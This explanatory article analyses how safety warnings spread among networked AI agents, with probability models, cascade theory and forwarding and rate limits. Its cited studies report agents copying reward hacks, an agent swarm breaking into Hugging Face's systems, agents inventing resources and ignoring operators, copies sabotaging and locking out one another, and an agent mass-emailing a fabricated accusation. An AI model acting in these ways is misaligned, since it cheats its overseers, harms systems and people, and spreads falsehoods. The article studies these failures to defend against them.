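# Cascades of safety alerts among AI agents

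## Safety notices among AI agents and how they spread

In an alert cascade, AI agents pass on a warning or act on it because other agents have done so. These agents work in groups, for instance on a shared codebase, and can warn one another about a hazard or an agent that breaks the rules. Such warnings can prevent harm, but some are wrong, and when dozens of agents repeat a wrong one, other agents can mistake the repetition for confirmation. This may lead to a false accusation, the isolation of a harmless agent or the shutdown of a whole system.

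Nobody seems to have run an experiment on a complete alert network of AI agents. The evidence comes from experiments on parts of the problem, from incidents, from alert systems that people built for other purposes, and from calculation.

### Agents and what they share

Here, an AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act as well as write. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools (running code, sending email, editing files), observes the result and starts again. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. The agents often communicate through a chat channel or direct requests from one program to another, but a folder they can all write to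 is enough to link them.

In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and file storage. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Reid and colleagues report that the four spent four days and more than eight hours each on the search, while humans kept telling them that there was no list. Their long-term memory made the problem worse, because an agent rereads the claims in its own notes the next day without anyone resending them.

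Companies were not yet connecting many agents on purpose in mid-2026, according to the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted. Agents mostly met by accident in documents, calendars and codebases that their users shared. The main exception was coding software in which one agent assigns subtasks to others. Laboratories have gone further, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers experiments with up to 80 agents, each on its own machine, with a shared forum and code repository.

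### Who warns whom

A safety notice is a message warning others of a suspected hazard or violation. Some come from working agents, since they see what their neighbours are doing. Others come from operators, the people who run the system, and from monitors, which are programs or models whose only task is to watch.

Warnings from working agents can reduce cheating by other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which code could pass only by breaking the rules. With one cheating teammate and no warning, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. A single warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted 64 honest ones in each. After three rounds, 30% of the agents were cheating when the honest agents kept silent,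 compared with 12% when they posted warnings. All these warnings were true, so the experiments don't show whether agents would respond less to false ones.

A monitor can catch a violation without stopping it from spreading. In the same study, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the team's record, where it was nearly always labeled "rejected". Agents may also ignore warnings from their operators, as happened in the AI Village.

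Not every agent warns others. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and notes that there is so far no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. Models differ greatly in how often they report. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, while most agents running on some other models copied the cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) suggests putting agents that report readily on teams with agents that cheat readily. The same study found that messages from peers had no effect on agents that had already decided what to do, so a warning has to come early to be useful, before anyone has had much time to check it.

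### Notices, claims and relays

On 30 January 2026, an agent posted a safety notice on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent reported that another agent, Rufio, had scanned 286 "skills", add-on packages that give agents new abilities. One of them was disguised as a weather tool and stole passwords and keys. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces the post.

The post is the notice, and the claim is the statement about the world that it contains, namely that one of these packages steals credentials. If a hundred agents had reposted the warning, there would have been a hundred more notices but still one claim. Relaying a claim means passing it on without checking it, so the post was a relay unless its author had repeated Rufio's scan. It was a good relay because it named the first observer and the scanning method, so a doubtful reader knew whom to ask and what to run.

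An accusation is a claim that a named agent or person did something wrong. "This developer is a thief" is an accusation, but "this package steals passwords" is not. The difference matters because an agent or person, unlike a package, has a reputation to lose and may have had an innocent reason.

If other agents delete the package or repost the warning because they see everyone else doing it, that is an alert cascade, even though the package really was malicious.

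### Three kinds of harm

A cascade can do damage through the number of messages alone, whether or not the alert is true. Anthropic let agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A channel for warnings can fill up in the same way as this one did with job requests, making the one notice that matters hard to find.

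False belief is a separate harm. Saying that an AI agent believes a false claim means only that it writes and acts as though the claim were true. The search for the 93 contacts is an example that did little harm beyond wasting time. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a larger example from the Hugging Face incident, in which agents told one another that a scorer would inspect their transcripts for legitimacy, and went to great effort over a check that did not exist.

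The third harm is wrong action, and a single mistaken observer with the power to act can cause it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the owner of several agents saw them answering each other, thought they were in an endless loop, panicked and took down one of them, Flux. A user had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. A true claim can also lead to wrong action if the response is out of proportion to it. The danger grows where a report is enough to remove an agent, as in the simplest of the mechanisms that *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) examines.

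A remedy for one of these harms may not help with the others. A limit on messages would have kept the job queue usable but would not have saved Flux.

### Two warnings in *Agents of Chaos*

Flux was one of six agents that Shapira and colleagues set up in early 2026. They let twenty AI researchers try to break the agents over two weeks. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine. It had email, a command line with no tool restrictions, and memory files it could rewrite, and it talked with people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one Discord server and ran on the model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira shared another and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner, and humans prompted most of what the agents did.

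In the study's sixteenth case, a researcher named Natalie separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later their owner, Andy, reminded them to deal with their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned Mira that Natalie was following a pattern of starting a genuine conversation about research, then asking for the contents of folders, then asking to move files. "She asked me the exact same thing," Doug wrote, calling it social engineering (manipulation to gain access). Mira asked Andy which of them had judged it better, conceded that Doug had a point, and said it would stop carrying out such requests from Natalie.

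Nobody had told the agents to share information with each other. Doug was right that Natalie was probing them, but it is less certain that Mira then behaved more carefully. The evidence is Mira's own announcement, and agents in this study were poor at keeping such promises. For example, Ash declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding in a conversation but kept responding.

The episode inspired case 11, which the researchers ran after the two weeks ended. Natalie deceived Ash about who was speaking and told it there was an emergency because a person named Haman Harasha was trying to harm Ash's owner and all Jews. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", after the villain of the Book of Esther. Natalie asked Ash to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other people too. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension blocked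 it. Within minutes, several recipients wrote to Natalie to ask what was going on.

By the definitions above, Ash relayed an accusation. The case is hardly a cascade, because the recipients whose reactions the study records asked questions instead of forwarding the email. It still shows how many people one relay can reach.

### What a recipient could have used

Both warnings accused a named person, and both came from an agent that the recipients knew. Checking the sender would not have distinguished them, because the email did come from Ash and a digital signature would only have confirmed that. Tone is not a much better guide, because genuine emergencies sound urgent too.

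The origin of the claim is more telling. Doug reported its own experience, while Ash had seen nothing and had only the word of the person writing to it. A recipient who asked how they knew would have got a useful answer from Doug and very little from Ash. Mira had handled the same request as Doug, so it could also check the details of Doug's warning by comparing the three steps with its own record. The people on Ash's mailing list had no such record.

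The warnings also differed in reach. Doug warned only the agent that was dealing with the same person, and only about one kind of request. If Doug had been wrong, a researcher would have had to wait for Andy to approve moving a file. Ash wrote to everyone it could, and an apology to the same list would not fully restore a real person's reputation.

A skilled liar could supply all these marks, and someone who wanted to discredit Natalie might have invented three plausible steps. The marks tell a recipient where to look, but the recipient still has to check a source that the first report could not have influenced. Doug and Mira failed to do this in another case. An email told them that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account, and they checked by asking that account. They were right to reject the email, but an impostor would have given them the same reassuring answer.

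Mira then put the question to Andy, who had the authority to settle it. Any recipient of a notice can do the same. A coordinator is a person or agent, like Andy, with the power to decide what to do about a notice.

These results do not measure how often agents warn well or badly. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one instance, and they did not report every failed attempt. The two cases also differ in the model, the channel and the supposed rank of the person speaking, any of which might explain the contrast. In a further test, an agent refused to publish a fake system announcement on Moltbook, although the researcher tried several disguises, so Ash's case does not show that agents pass on whatever they hear.

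### A fleet of 60 agents

In a simple invented example, a company runs 60 agents that maintain its software and share a chat channel. Agent A sees that agent B has switched off a check on the company's backups, and posts that B is sabotaging the backups. In fact, the change was scheduled maintenance.

A saw B switch off the check and guessed that it was sabotage, but A's post does not distinguish the observation from the guess. The other 58 agents did not see what happened, so they cannot tell from the post which part A witnessed.

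Agents do make this kind of mistake about motives. Anthropic had three copies of a model work on the same program. It told each copy to translate the program into a different programming language and didn't mention the others. All the models tested quickly assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose. The copies sabotaged one another's work, and in many runs one ended the conflict by locking the others out. An outside agent once made this mistake about Ash, putting it on a public list of "arrests" for credential theft after an incident in which Natalie had sent Ash a made-up password and then asked it to delete the email.

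In the fleet, A's post could cause all three harms. Replies and reposts could bury other messages in the channel. Agents could record in their memory files that B is a saboteur and keep refusing its requests long after the maintenance is over. An agent with sufficient rights could quarantine B, isolating it while someone examines the suspicion. If B was the agent due to switch the check back on, the check would stay off, and the backups would be in the danger that A had wrongly announced.

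Ignoring A is not a safe policy either. If an intruder had taken control of B, A could have posted the same words, and they might have been the company's only warning before it lost its backups.

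## Why repeated claims are not independent evidence

How much the other 58 agents should believe A depends on how rare sabotage is and how often observers report it by mistake. Suppose that 1% of the times an agent switches off the backup check are sabotage, and that an observer reports sabotage in 90% of the real cases and 5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, but they suit a rare offence and a fairly careful observer.

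### What another report adds

Of 10,000 switch-offs, 100 are sabotage, and observers report 90 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless, and observers wrongly report 495 of those. Only 90 of the 585 reports are true, so A's post raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 15%. That is a good reason to investigate, but B is still probably innocent.

Suppose agent C was also watching and reports sabotage without having seen A's post. Two such observers would both report 81 of the 100 real cases but only about 25 of the 9,900 harmless ones, because both would have to make the 5% error. The probability of sabotage rises to about 77%, and a third independent report would raise it to about 98%.

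The odds that B committed sabotage start at 1 to 99. A report is 18 times as likely if the sabotage is real (90%) as if it is not (5%), so each independent report multiplies the odds by 18. Reports are independent if, once you know whether B is guilty, knowing one observer's report does not help you predict another's.

If agents D, E and F repost A's message without checking it, their posts are equally likely whether A is right or wrong, so they multiply the odds by 1. The probability stays at 15% after three reposts, and would after fifty. An agent that mistook the three reposts for independent observations would count four reports and put the probability at 99.9% instead of 15%.

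A relay can add some information if the sender is selective, for example if D reposts an accusation only when it fits something D has seen B do. Silence can also be evidence, but only from agents that were watching. If C was watching and reported nothing, the probability that the accusation is true drops from 15% to about 2%, because an observer misses only one real case in ten. A reader of the channel therefore needs to know which agents could have seen B, which a count of posts does not show.

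### Why sensible agents may follow the crowd

The agents that relayed A's post had no evidence of their own to weigh against it. Even agents that have their own evidence may set it aside, and they can be right to do so. Two economics papers from 1992 explain why: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which an agent's action does not depend on its private signal, the evidence that only it has.

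In a simple version, agents decide one after another whether to refuse B's requests. Each agent sees what the earlier agents chose but not why, and has a private clue about B's guilt that is right two times out of three. Before any clues, B is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

The first agent follows its clue. The second makes the same choice if its clue agrees. If its clue disagrees, the two clues cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose both refuse B, and the third agent has a clue that B is innocent. The first refusal must come from a clue against B. The second probably does too, but it may come from the coin toss. The two refusals are 2.5 times as likely if B is guilty as if B is innocent, and the third agent's clue halves that ratio to 1.25. B is still more likely to be guilty, so the third agent refuses B despite its own clue.

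The third agent would have refused B whatever its clue, so the others learn nothing about that clue from its choice. The fourth agent faces the same odds as the third and refuses too, and so does every agent after it.

None of these agents has reasoned badly, yet the group does poorly. It ends in a wrong cascade in 2 cases out of 7, or 29%, which is hardly better than the 33% error rate of an agent acting alone. If 58 agents each voted by their own clue, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The group falls short of this because its members see one another's choices but not the clues behind them.

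A cascade of this sort is fragile because it rests on the first two choices, no matter how many agents join it. If someone publishes one more ordinary clue, in B's favour, the odds of guilt fall to 1.25 to 1, and the next agent whose own clue favours B will act on that clue. This happens only because the agents in the model know that followers' choices add no evidence. An agent that treated every refusal as new evidence would grow more certain of B's guilt with each one, and the published clue would hardly change its view.

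Many language models seem to give too much weight to a crowd's choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on 13 models chose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and others did not. When agents saw the counts, parallel groups of 720 agents came to favour different songs. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing alone did. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, this was true of all 13.

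On the study's main measure, agents that saw the counts strayed about nine times as far from independent judgment as people did in an earlier experiment with the same design. When the songs were listed in order of popularity, the agents strayed four times as far as people. The agents' cascades were also less likely to self-correct. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure.

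The comparison with people is rough, since they chose which songs to download and the agents only read lyrics. A preference for a song also can't be false, so the experiment measures how much a visible count influences choices, not how readily agents believe an accusation. That influence doesn't depend on evidence. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes a study in which groups of agents settled on the same choice even though there was no right answer and nobody rewarded them for agreeing.

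### Copying and shared causes

Reports may not be independent even if no agent copies another. Agents that never communicate can make the same mistake because they run on the same model or read the same faulty log. Unlike copying, a shared cause may leave no trace in the message history, and the reports can arrive separately and in different words.

Suppose that several agents read one log of B's commands instead of watching B. When sabotage is real, the log shows it 90% of the time, and every reader reports it. In 2% of harmless cases, a fault in the log makes the change look like sabotage, and every reader reports that too. Each reader also misreads a correct log in about 3% of harmless cases, so a single reader has the same 5% false-alarm rate as A. Out of 10,000 switch-offs, all the readers would report 90 real sabotages and 198 harmless changes. Even if every reader reports sabotage,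 the probability that it is real cannot rise above about 31%, however many readers there are.

| Posts reporting sabotage | Separate observers | One observer, then relays | Readers of one log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 98% | 15% | 31% |

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model for a vote among nine agents, in which a hidden failure changes the error rate of all nine at once. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a more general limit. If all the agents work from the same incomplete picture of a case, adding agents cannot reduce the error rate below a certain level, and no statistic calculated from their answers distinguishes a right consensus from a wrong one. The log's readers cannot settle by discussion whether the log is faulty, so someone has to check a source other than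 the log.

A common measure of the loss is the number of independent reports that a group of reports is equivalent to. For *n* reports whose errors have correlation ρ, the usual formula is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is equivalent to more than 2. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that any number of perfectly correlated votes have the weight of one.

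*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured how independent agents' answers were in groups of three. After twelve rounds of debate, each group was equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. When each agent reconsidered its own answer for twelve rounds without debate, the figure was 1.70 to 2.10. These agents couldn't copy one another, so the figure must have fallen short of 3 because of something they had in common, such as their training or questions that were hard for all of them. Debate removed most of the remaining independence. Across models, the main effect the study found was stronger agreement on wrong answers.

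Adding more agents may not add much independent evidence. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that when agents attend to only a few of the messages they receive, their combined reports count for less than a fixed number of independent reports, however large the group grows. Having agents attend to more messages removes this limit, but only in networks where influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of connections.

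There is only weak evidence that using models from several companies solves the problem of shared causes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. The errors of more accurate judges were not necessarily more independent. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, counting every vote as independent produced a clear winner, while a test that allowed for the correlation did not.

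Agents can be too quick to call their own checks independent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which an agent told a colleague that it could not reach the internet. The colleague had found the same and wrote of "two independent agents, two independent checks, same conclusion". Nobody in that team had access, but two failed connections can't establish that for a whole team. The same reasoning led to failure in a case where one member had access but had not discovered it.

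In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents Doug and Mira both relied on Andy's Discord account to tell them whether an impostor had taken it over. An impostor would have given the same answer as Andy, so the answer barely changes the odds of an impostor, and neither does a second agent asking the same account. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agents' agreement strengthened their shared mistake when it should have served as a backup. The agents happened to reach the right conclusion, so anyone who judged the check by its result would have thought it sound. A phone call to Andy would have been a better test, because an impostor on Discord could not have answered it.

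### How one error gathers support

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single error through six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source. They counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it, leaving out those that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error. Some teams had a reviewer or a quality checker, but these did not reliably stop the error.

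In teams where a central agent hands out work, an error that began with that agent reached everyone. When the error began with an ordinary worker, the rate of spread was 9.7% in one framework, LangGraph, and 15.9% in another, CrewAI. Later corrections also had more contaminated work to undo, with an average of one round before a correction at the second step and almost four before a correction at the sixth.

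Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula much like those for infectious disease. In each round, every colleague that holds the false claim and whose messages an agent reads has a chance β of passing it on. The agent escapes only if all of them fail, so with *k* such colleagues its chance of adopting the claim is 1 − (1 − β)^*k*. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with a chance δ per round. The claim spreads at first if β times the number of colleagues that each agent reads is greater than δ. (In an uneven network, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections takes the place of that number.)

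For teams in which agents broadcast to one another, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With those values, an agent adopts a claim 37% of the time after hearing it from one colleague and 75% of the time after hearing it from three. Yet all three colleagues got the claim from the same notice, so the second and third copies should not have made the agent more likely to adopt it. Xie and colleagues fitted the values to average curves for whole teams and did not directly test how a single agent responds to one copy versus three. They also regard the condition for spreading as a rough guide, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

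They also found that a false claim inserted in plain words into the agents' ordinary messages rarely affected the team's final product. When they presented such a claim as company policy or as an urgent fix for a nonexistent security threat, it got into 77% to 100% of the final products in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. An agent that sees a message as a warning may be less inclined to question it, which is useful if the warning is true.

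A claim can also gather support without anyone sending another message. In the AI Village, belief in the invented list of 93 contacts lasted because of a file. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, Sonnet took o3's request to look up the list as an instruction to create one. Because o3 had asked for the list by name, the file was very likely to exist even if the list did not, so an agent that later found the file should not have counted it as evidence. The file was also empty, which, if anything, counted against the list.

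The search then produced more lookalikes of the list. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and came up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet did something similar and included three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky blames the spread on sycophantic agreement, the tendency of models to go along with what others tell them. The agents ran on models from different companies, but this did not protect them. Tekofsky reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, has not invented resources as o3 did, and treats such episodes as proof of what can happen, not as a measure of how often it does.

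Agents can reach a false consensus from true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of evidence and decided whether to accept a rumour. They accepted it more than half the time, whether the group decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case. Agents that gave different explanations could still rely on the same unverified link between the facts.

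A claims both that B switched off the check and that B meant harm. Any of the 58 other agents could see in the log that B switched off the check, then post that it had confirmed A's report. It would have confirmed only the part that nobody disputes. Even fifty accurate readings of the log would not be evidence about B's intent, though the maintenance schedule would be.

### What a summary leaves out

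Agents often have to rely on another agent's account of the evidence. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, studied what happens when that account is wrong. A worker agent read a passage of fiction and answered a question about it, and then another agent pressured it by arguing for the wrong answer. The worker reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that had to give the final answer without seeing the passage or the argument.

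The five aggregators included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, models that the same argument could not mislead directly. They made no errors in 780 trials with honest workers, but when the workers were under pressure, they were wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of trials, depending on the model. Almost all of these errors came from the worker. When the worker had fallen for the argument, the aggregator repeated the mistake in 751 of 757 cases. When the aggregators also received the original passage, they again made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were as mistaken as before. The aggregators could spot the error, but without the passage they had nothing to compare the report with.

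Summaries can also omit signs that something is wrong. In another of Wang and Mannby's tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had to answer questions from documents that included false records with no proper trace of their origin. When the main agent read the documents itself, it noticed the missing origin in all 180 runs and accepted the false answer once. When it had a weaker model read them, that model reported the problem in only 96 of 180 runs, and the main agent accepted the false answer in 75. With an equally strong helper, there were no errors in 180 runs, so the errors came more from the weaker model's reading than from delegation itself.

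Of the 96 reports that mentioned the problem, 21 still ended in a wrong answer. Agents accepted the same false report 85% of the time when it came as the result of a task they had delegated, compared with 46% when it came as a message from a colleague.

Something similar happens when an agent summarises its own past. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that agents can often catch a mistake within a session by checking their logs. But after enough summaries, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent takes it as given. "A says that B sabotaged the backups" can become "B sabotaged the backups" without anyone deciding that A was right.

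Passing text from agent to agent can reduce unsupported claims. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and wrote an improved version. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the rewriting removed some true statements along with the unsupported ones.

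This result is compatible with the aggregators' failures. An agent that rewrites an answer about photosynthesis can use what it learned in training to correct another agent's mistakes. The aggregators had no information about the fictional story beyond the worker's report. Most safety notices are more like the story, because a model's training data contains nothing about what B did last night.

### Going back to the source

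Wang and Mannby also compared different verifiers, agents that check an answer before the system accepts it. In a simulation with three models, a verifier that quoted the original source prevented every error. A verifier that stated the correct answer without quoting the source worked equally well for two of the models, but less well for GPT-4o mini. They then tested verifiers in a real coding product, which gave the false answer in 15 of 40 runs without one. That number fell to 3 with a verifier that required a quotation from the original record, and to 1 with a verifier told only that the documents might be unreliable.

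The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance, so the test gives no reason to prefer quotation to suspicion. But the test counts only false answers that got through, and a suspicious agent might also dismiss true warnings. In an alert network, that could do as much harm as believing false ones. Quotation also lets a reader check the quoted record. In a further test, the main agent read the record itself and made no errors in 40 runs.

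Nobody can check every source by hand in a busy channel, so Xie and colleagues built a program to do part of the work. It sits between the agents and records who first made each claim and who passed it on. It splits every message into single claims and compares each one with those it has already confirmed. If the confirmed claims imply the new one, the program lets it through. If they contradict it, the program returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. It treats all other claims as unverified and, depending on the setting, either looks for evidence on them or passes them on labeled as uncertain.

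Under this arrangement, repeating a claim does nothing to verify it, because the program compares new messages only with confirmed claims. A's accusation would still be unverified even if a hundred agents repeated it.

Xie and colleagues tested the program in three of the frameworks. In the lightest setting, which labels uncertain claims without checking them, 89% of runs produced a final product free of the planted error. Checking every uncertain claim raised this to 94%. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, 32% of runs were free of the error. The strictest setting took 218 seconds per usable result, compared with 92 for self-review, and the models processed about four and a half times as much text. It was also less effective against claims presented as urgent security fixes in LangGraph, where 23% of runs still ended with the error in the final product.

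When Xie and colleagues let the program screen messages but not hold them back, it protected only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no defence. Splitting messages into single claims also mattered, because without it the program protected only 40% of runs. With a message such as A's post, the program could confirm that B switched off the check and hold back the claim of sabotage, whereas a system that judges whole messages has to accept or reject both.

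The program checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built, with a language model as judge. A company would need its own equivalent for the backups, such as a maintenance calendar that the agents cannot edit. If nobody had entered the scheduled work there, the program could not clear B.

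## How notices multiply, and limits on forwarding and acknowledgement

Checking a claim takes time, and A's accusation can keep spreading while someone looks for the maintenance schedule. How far it spreads depends mainly on how many new relays each notice causes.

### When a notice spreads and when it dies out

Suppose every notice goes to five agents, and each has a 30% chance of relaying it to five more. Each notice then causes 1.5 relays on average, those cause 2.25, and the tenth step adds about 58. If the chance is 10%, each notice causes 0.5 relays on average, and the original and all its relays add up to an average of 2 notices.

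The number of relays tends to grow at every step if each notice leads to more than one relay on average, and the chain dies out if the average is below 1. Epidemiologists call the equivalent average for infections R. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the original notice, is 1 / (1 − R), so an R of 0.9 still produces ten notices on average. If each notice goes to five recipients, R reaches 1 when each recipient has a 20% chance of relaying it.

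R is an average, so the spread of any one notice depends partly on chance. With an R of 1.5, 17% of notices in this example are never relayed, and another 15% die out later. A company that posts one test alarm and sees it die out has learned little about whether the next one will spread.

In a group of 60 agents, a spreading notice soon reaches agents that have already heard it. The notices stop multiplying if agents forward only the first copy they get, but not if they forward every copy.

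### Why loops don't end by themselves

Computer networks have the same problem. In flooding, a simple way of sending a message to every machine, each machine passes what it receives to all its neighbours except the one that sent it. Suppose three agents follow this rule. A sends a notice to B and C, B passes it to C, and C passes it to B. B and C then each pass the new copy to A, which sends both on again, so two copies circulate forever. With four agents, everyone has the notice after the first step, but the number of copies still doubles at every step, from 3 to 6 to 12, and the tenth step alone brings 1,536 messages.

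On an office network, copies of a message can multiply until they crowd out all ordinary traffic, which engineers call a broadcast storm. Plugging both ends of one cable into the same switch (the box that connects the machines) can be enough to start one. Messages at this level of the network carry no count of how far they have travelled, so the switch keeps forwarding them.

Either a hop limit or a memory of past messages ends the loop. A hop limit is a number in each message that drops by one at every relay, and agents discard the message when the number reaches zero. With a memory, each agent records which messages it has seen and ignores repeats, so the four agents send nine messages in total and then stop.

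Shapira and colleagues deliberately created a loop between two agents, Ash and Flux. A researcher instructed each agent to answer everything the other wrote by commenting on it and asking something further, so each message caused exactly one more. The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (fragments of words). During it, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

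Filtering out messages already seen would not have ended this loop, because every message was new. A rate limit would not have ended it either, since the pair averaged fewer than 300 tokens an hour. A hop limit would have worked, but only if each reply continued the count from the message it answered. The messaging software would have to keep that count, because an agent could easily leave it out when writing a new message.

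In another attempt, Flux mistook its own posts for those of a second Flux and began publishing its source code to compare itself with its supposed twin. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Ash had correctly diagnosed the problem but did not step in. An alert channel should therefore not show agents their own notices as though someone else had sent them.

Most tools for building agents already include a limit on the number of steps, but a limit works only if it covers the part that repeats. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, used an automated tool to search the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. That is under 1% of projects, but the tool finds only loops visible in the code, so it would have missed the agreement between Ash and Flux. Developers had left limits out, set them so that they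 had no effect, or put them outside the loop. In one project, the program kept calling the model again as long as its replies contained web search requests, and the program's break command ended only a smaller loop inside the main one.

### Three limits on forwarding

A forwarding cap can limit how far a notice travels, how often an agent passes it on or how many agents receive it. Suppose A sends its accusation to five of the other 59 agents in the company's fleet, and every agent forwards each copy it receives to five others. Without a cap, the fifth step alone would produce 3,125 messages, or about 52 for each agent.

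A forward-once rule lets each agent pass on a given notice only once. The software gives the notice an identifier. When an agent forwards the notice, its copy of the software stores the identifier and blocks a second attempt. Sixty agents can then send at most 300 messages. If they choose their recipients at random, the notice reaches all 59 other agents about three times out of four and rarely misses more than one. The rule depends on deduplication to recognise a reworded notice as the same one.

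Limiting each agent to forwarding a notice once does not stop agents from receiving the same claim repeatedly. If 60 agents receive 300 messages in total, each gets an average of five copies from different senders, though every copy comes from A's single observation.

A hop limit of two stops the notice after A's recipients have forwarded it once. A sends 5 messages and the recipients send 25, so at most 30 other agents hear the claim. If agents choose recipients at random, some are chosen more than once, and only about 24 hear it. With a third hop and the forward-once rule, about 53 would. The right limit depends heavily on the size of the group, since one that suits 60 agents could let a notice reach everyone in a team of ten.

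A recipient limit restricts how many agents each sender may choose, and R can never exceed that number. If every agent forwards once to two others, the group sends at most 120 messages and the notice reaches about 47 agents. If each agent forwards it to only one other, the notice travels in a line until it reaches an agent that has already forwarded it, typically after about nine agents.

| Limit in a group of 60 | Most messages | Other agents reached, on average |
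|---|---|---|
| Five recipients, forward once | 300 | Nearly all 59 |
| Two recipients, forward once | 120 | About 47 |
| One recipient, forward once | 60 | About 9 |
| Five recipients, two hops | 30 | About 24 |

These figures assume that every agent forwards everything it is allowed to and chooses recipients at random. Real agents would forward less and would mostly write to the agents they work with. Those agents are also in contact with one another, so more of the messages would go to agents that had already received the notice.

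### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many messages an agent may send in a given time. The usual method is the token bucket. Each agent has an imaginary bucket of tokens, and each message it sends uses up one token. The bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. When it is empty, the software holds or discards the next message.

If the bucket holds *b* tokens and gains *r* per hour, an agent can send at most *b* + *rt* messages in *t* hours. With a bucket of five and a new token every ten minutes, an agent can report five hazards in quick succession, but at most 11 in an hour. The programs that Anthropic's agents wrote to request job slots 30 times a second would have made 108,000 requests in an hour.

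Sixty agents with such buckets could still post 660 messages in the first hour and 360 in each hour after that. A single bucket for the whole channel would limit the total, but one noisy agent could empty it and silence the other 59. Some network switches have a similar safeguard against broadcast storms. When broadcast traffic exceeds a set volume, they drop all broadcast messages, including useful ones.

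A rate limit slows a cascade but doesn't bring R below 1. If the software queues the excess messages, it still sends every relay eventually, and an alarm with 20 messages ahead of it arrives more than three hours late. If the software discards the excess, which notices get through depends on who wrote first.

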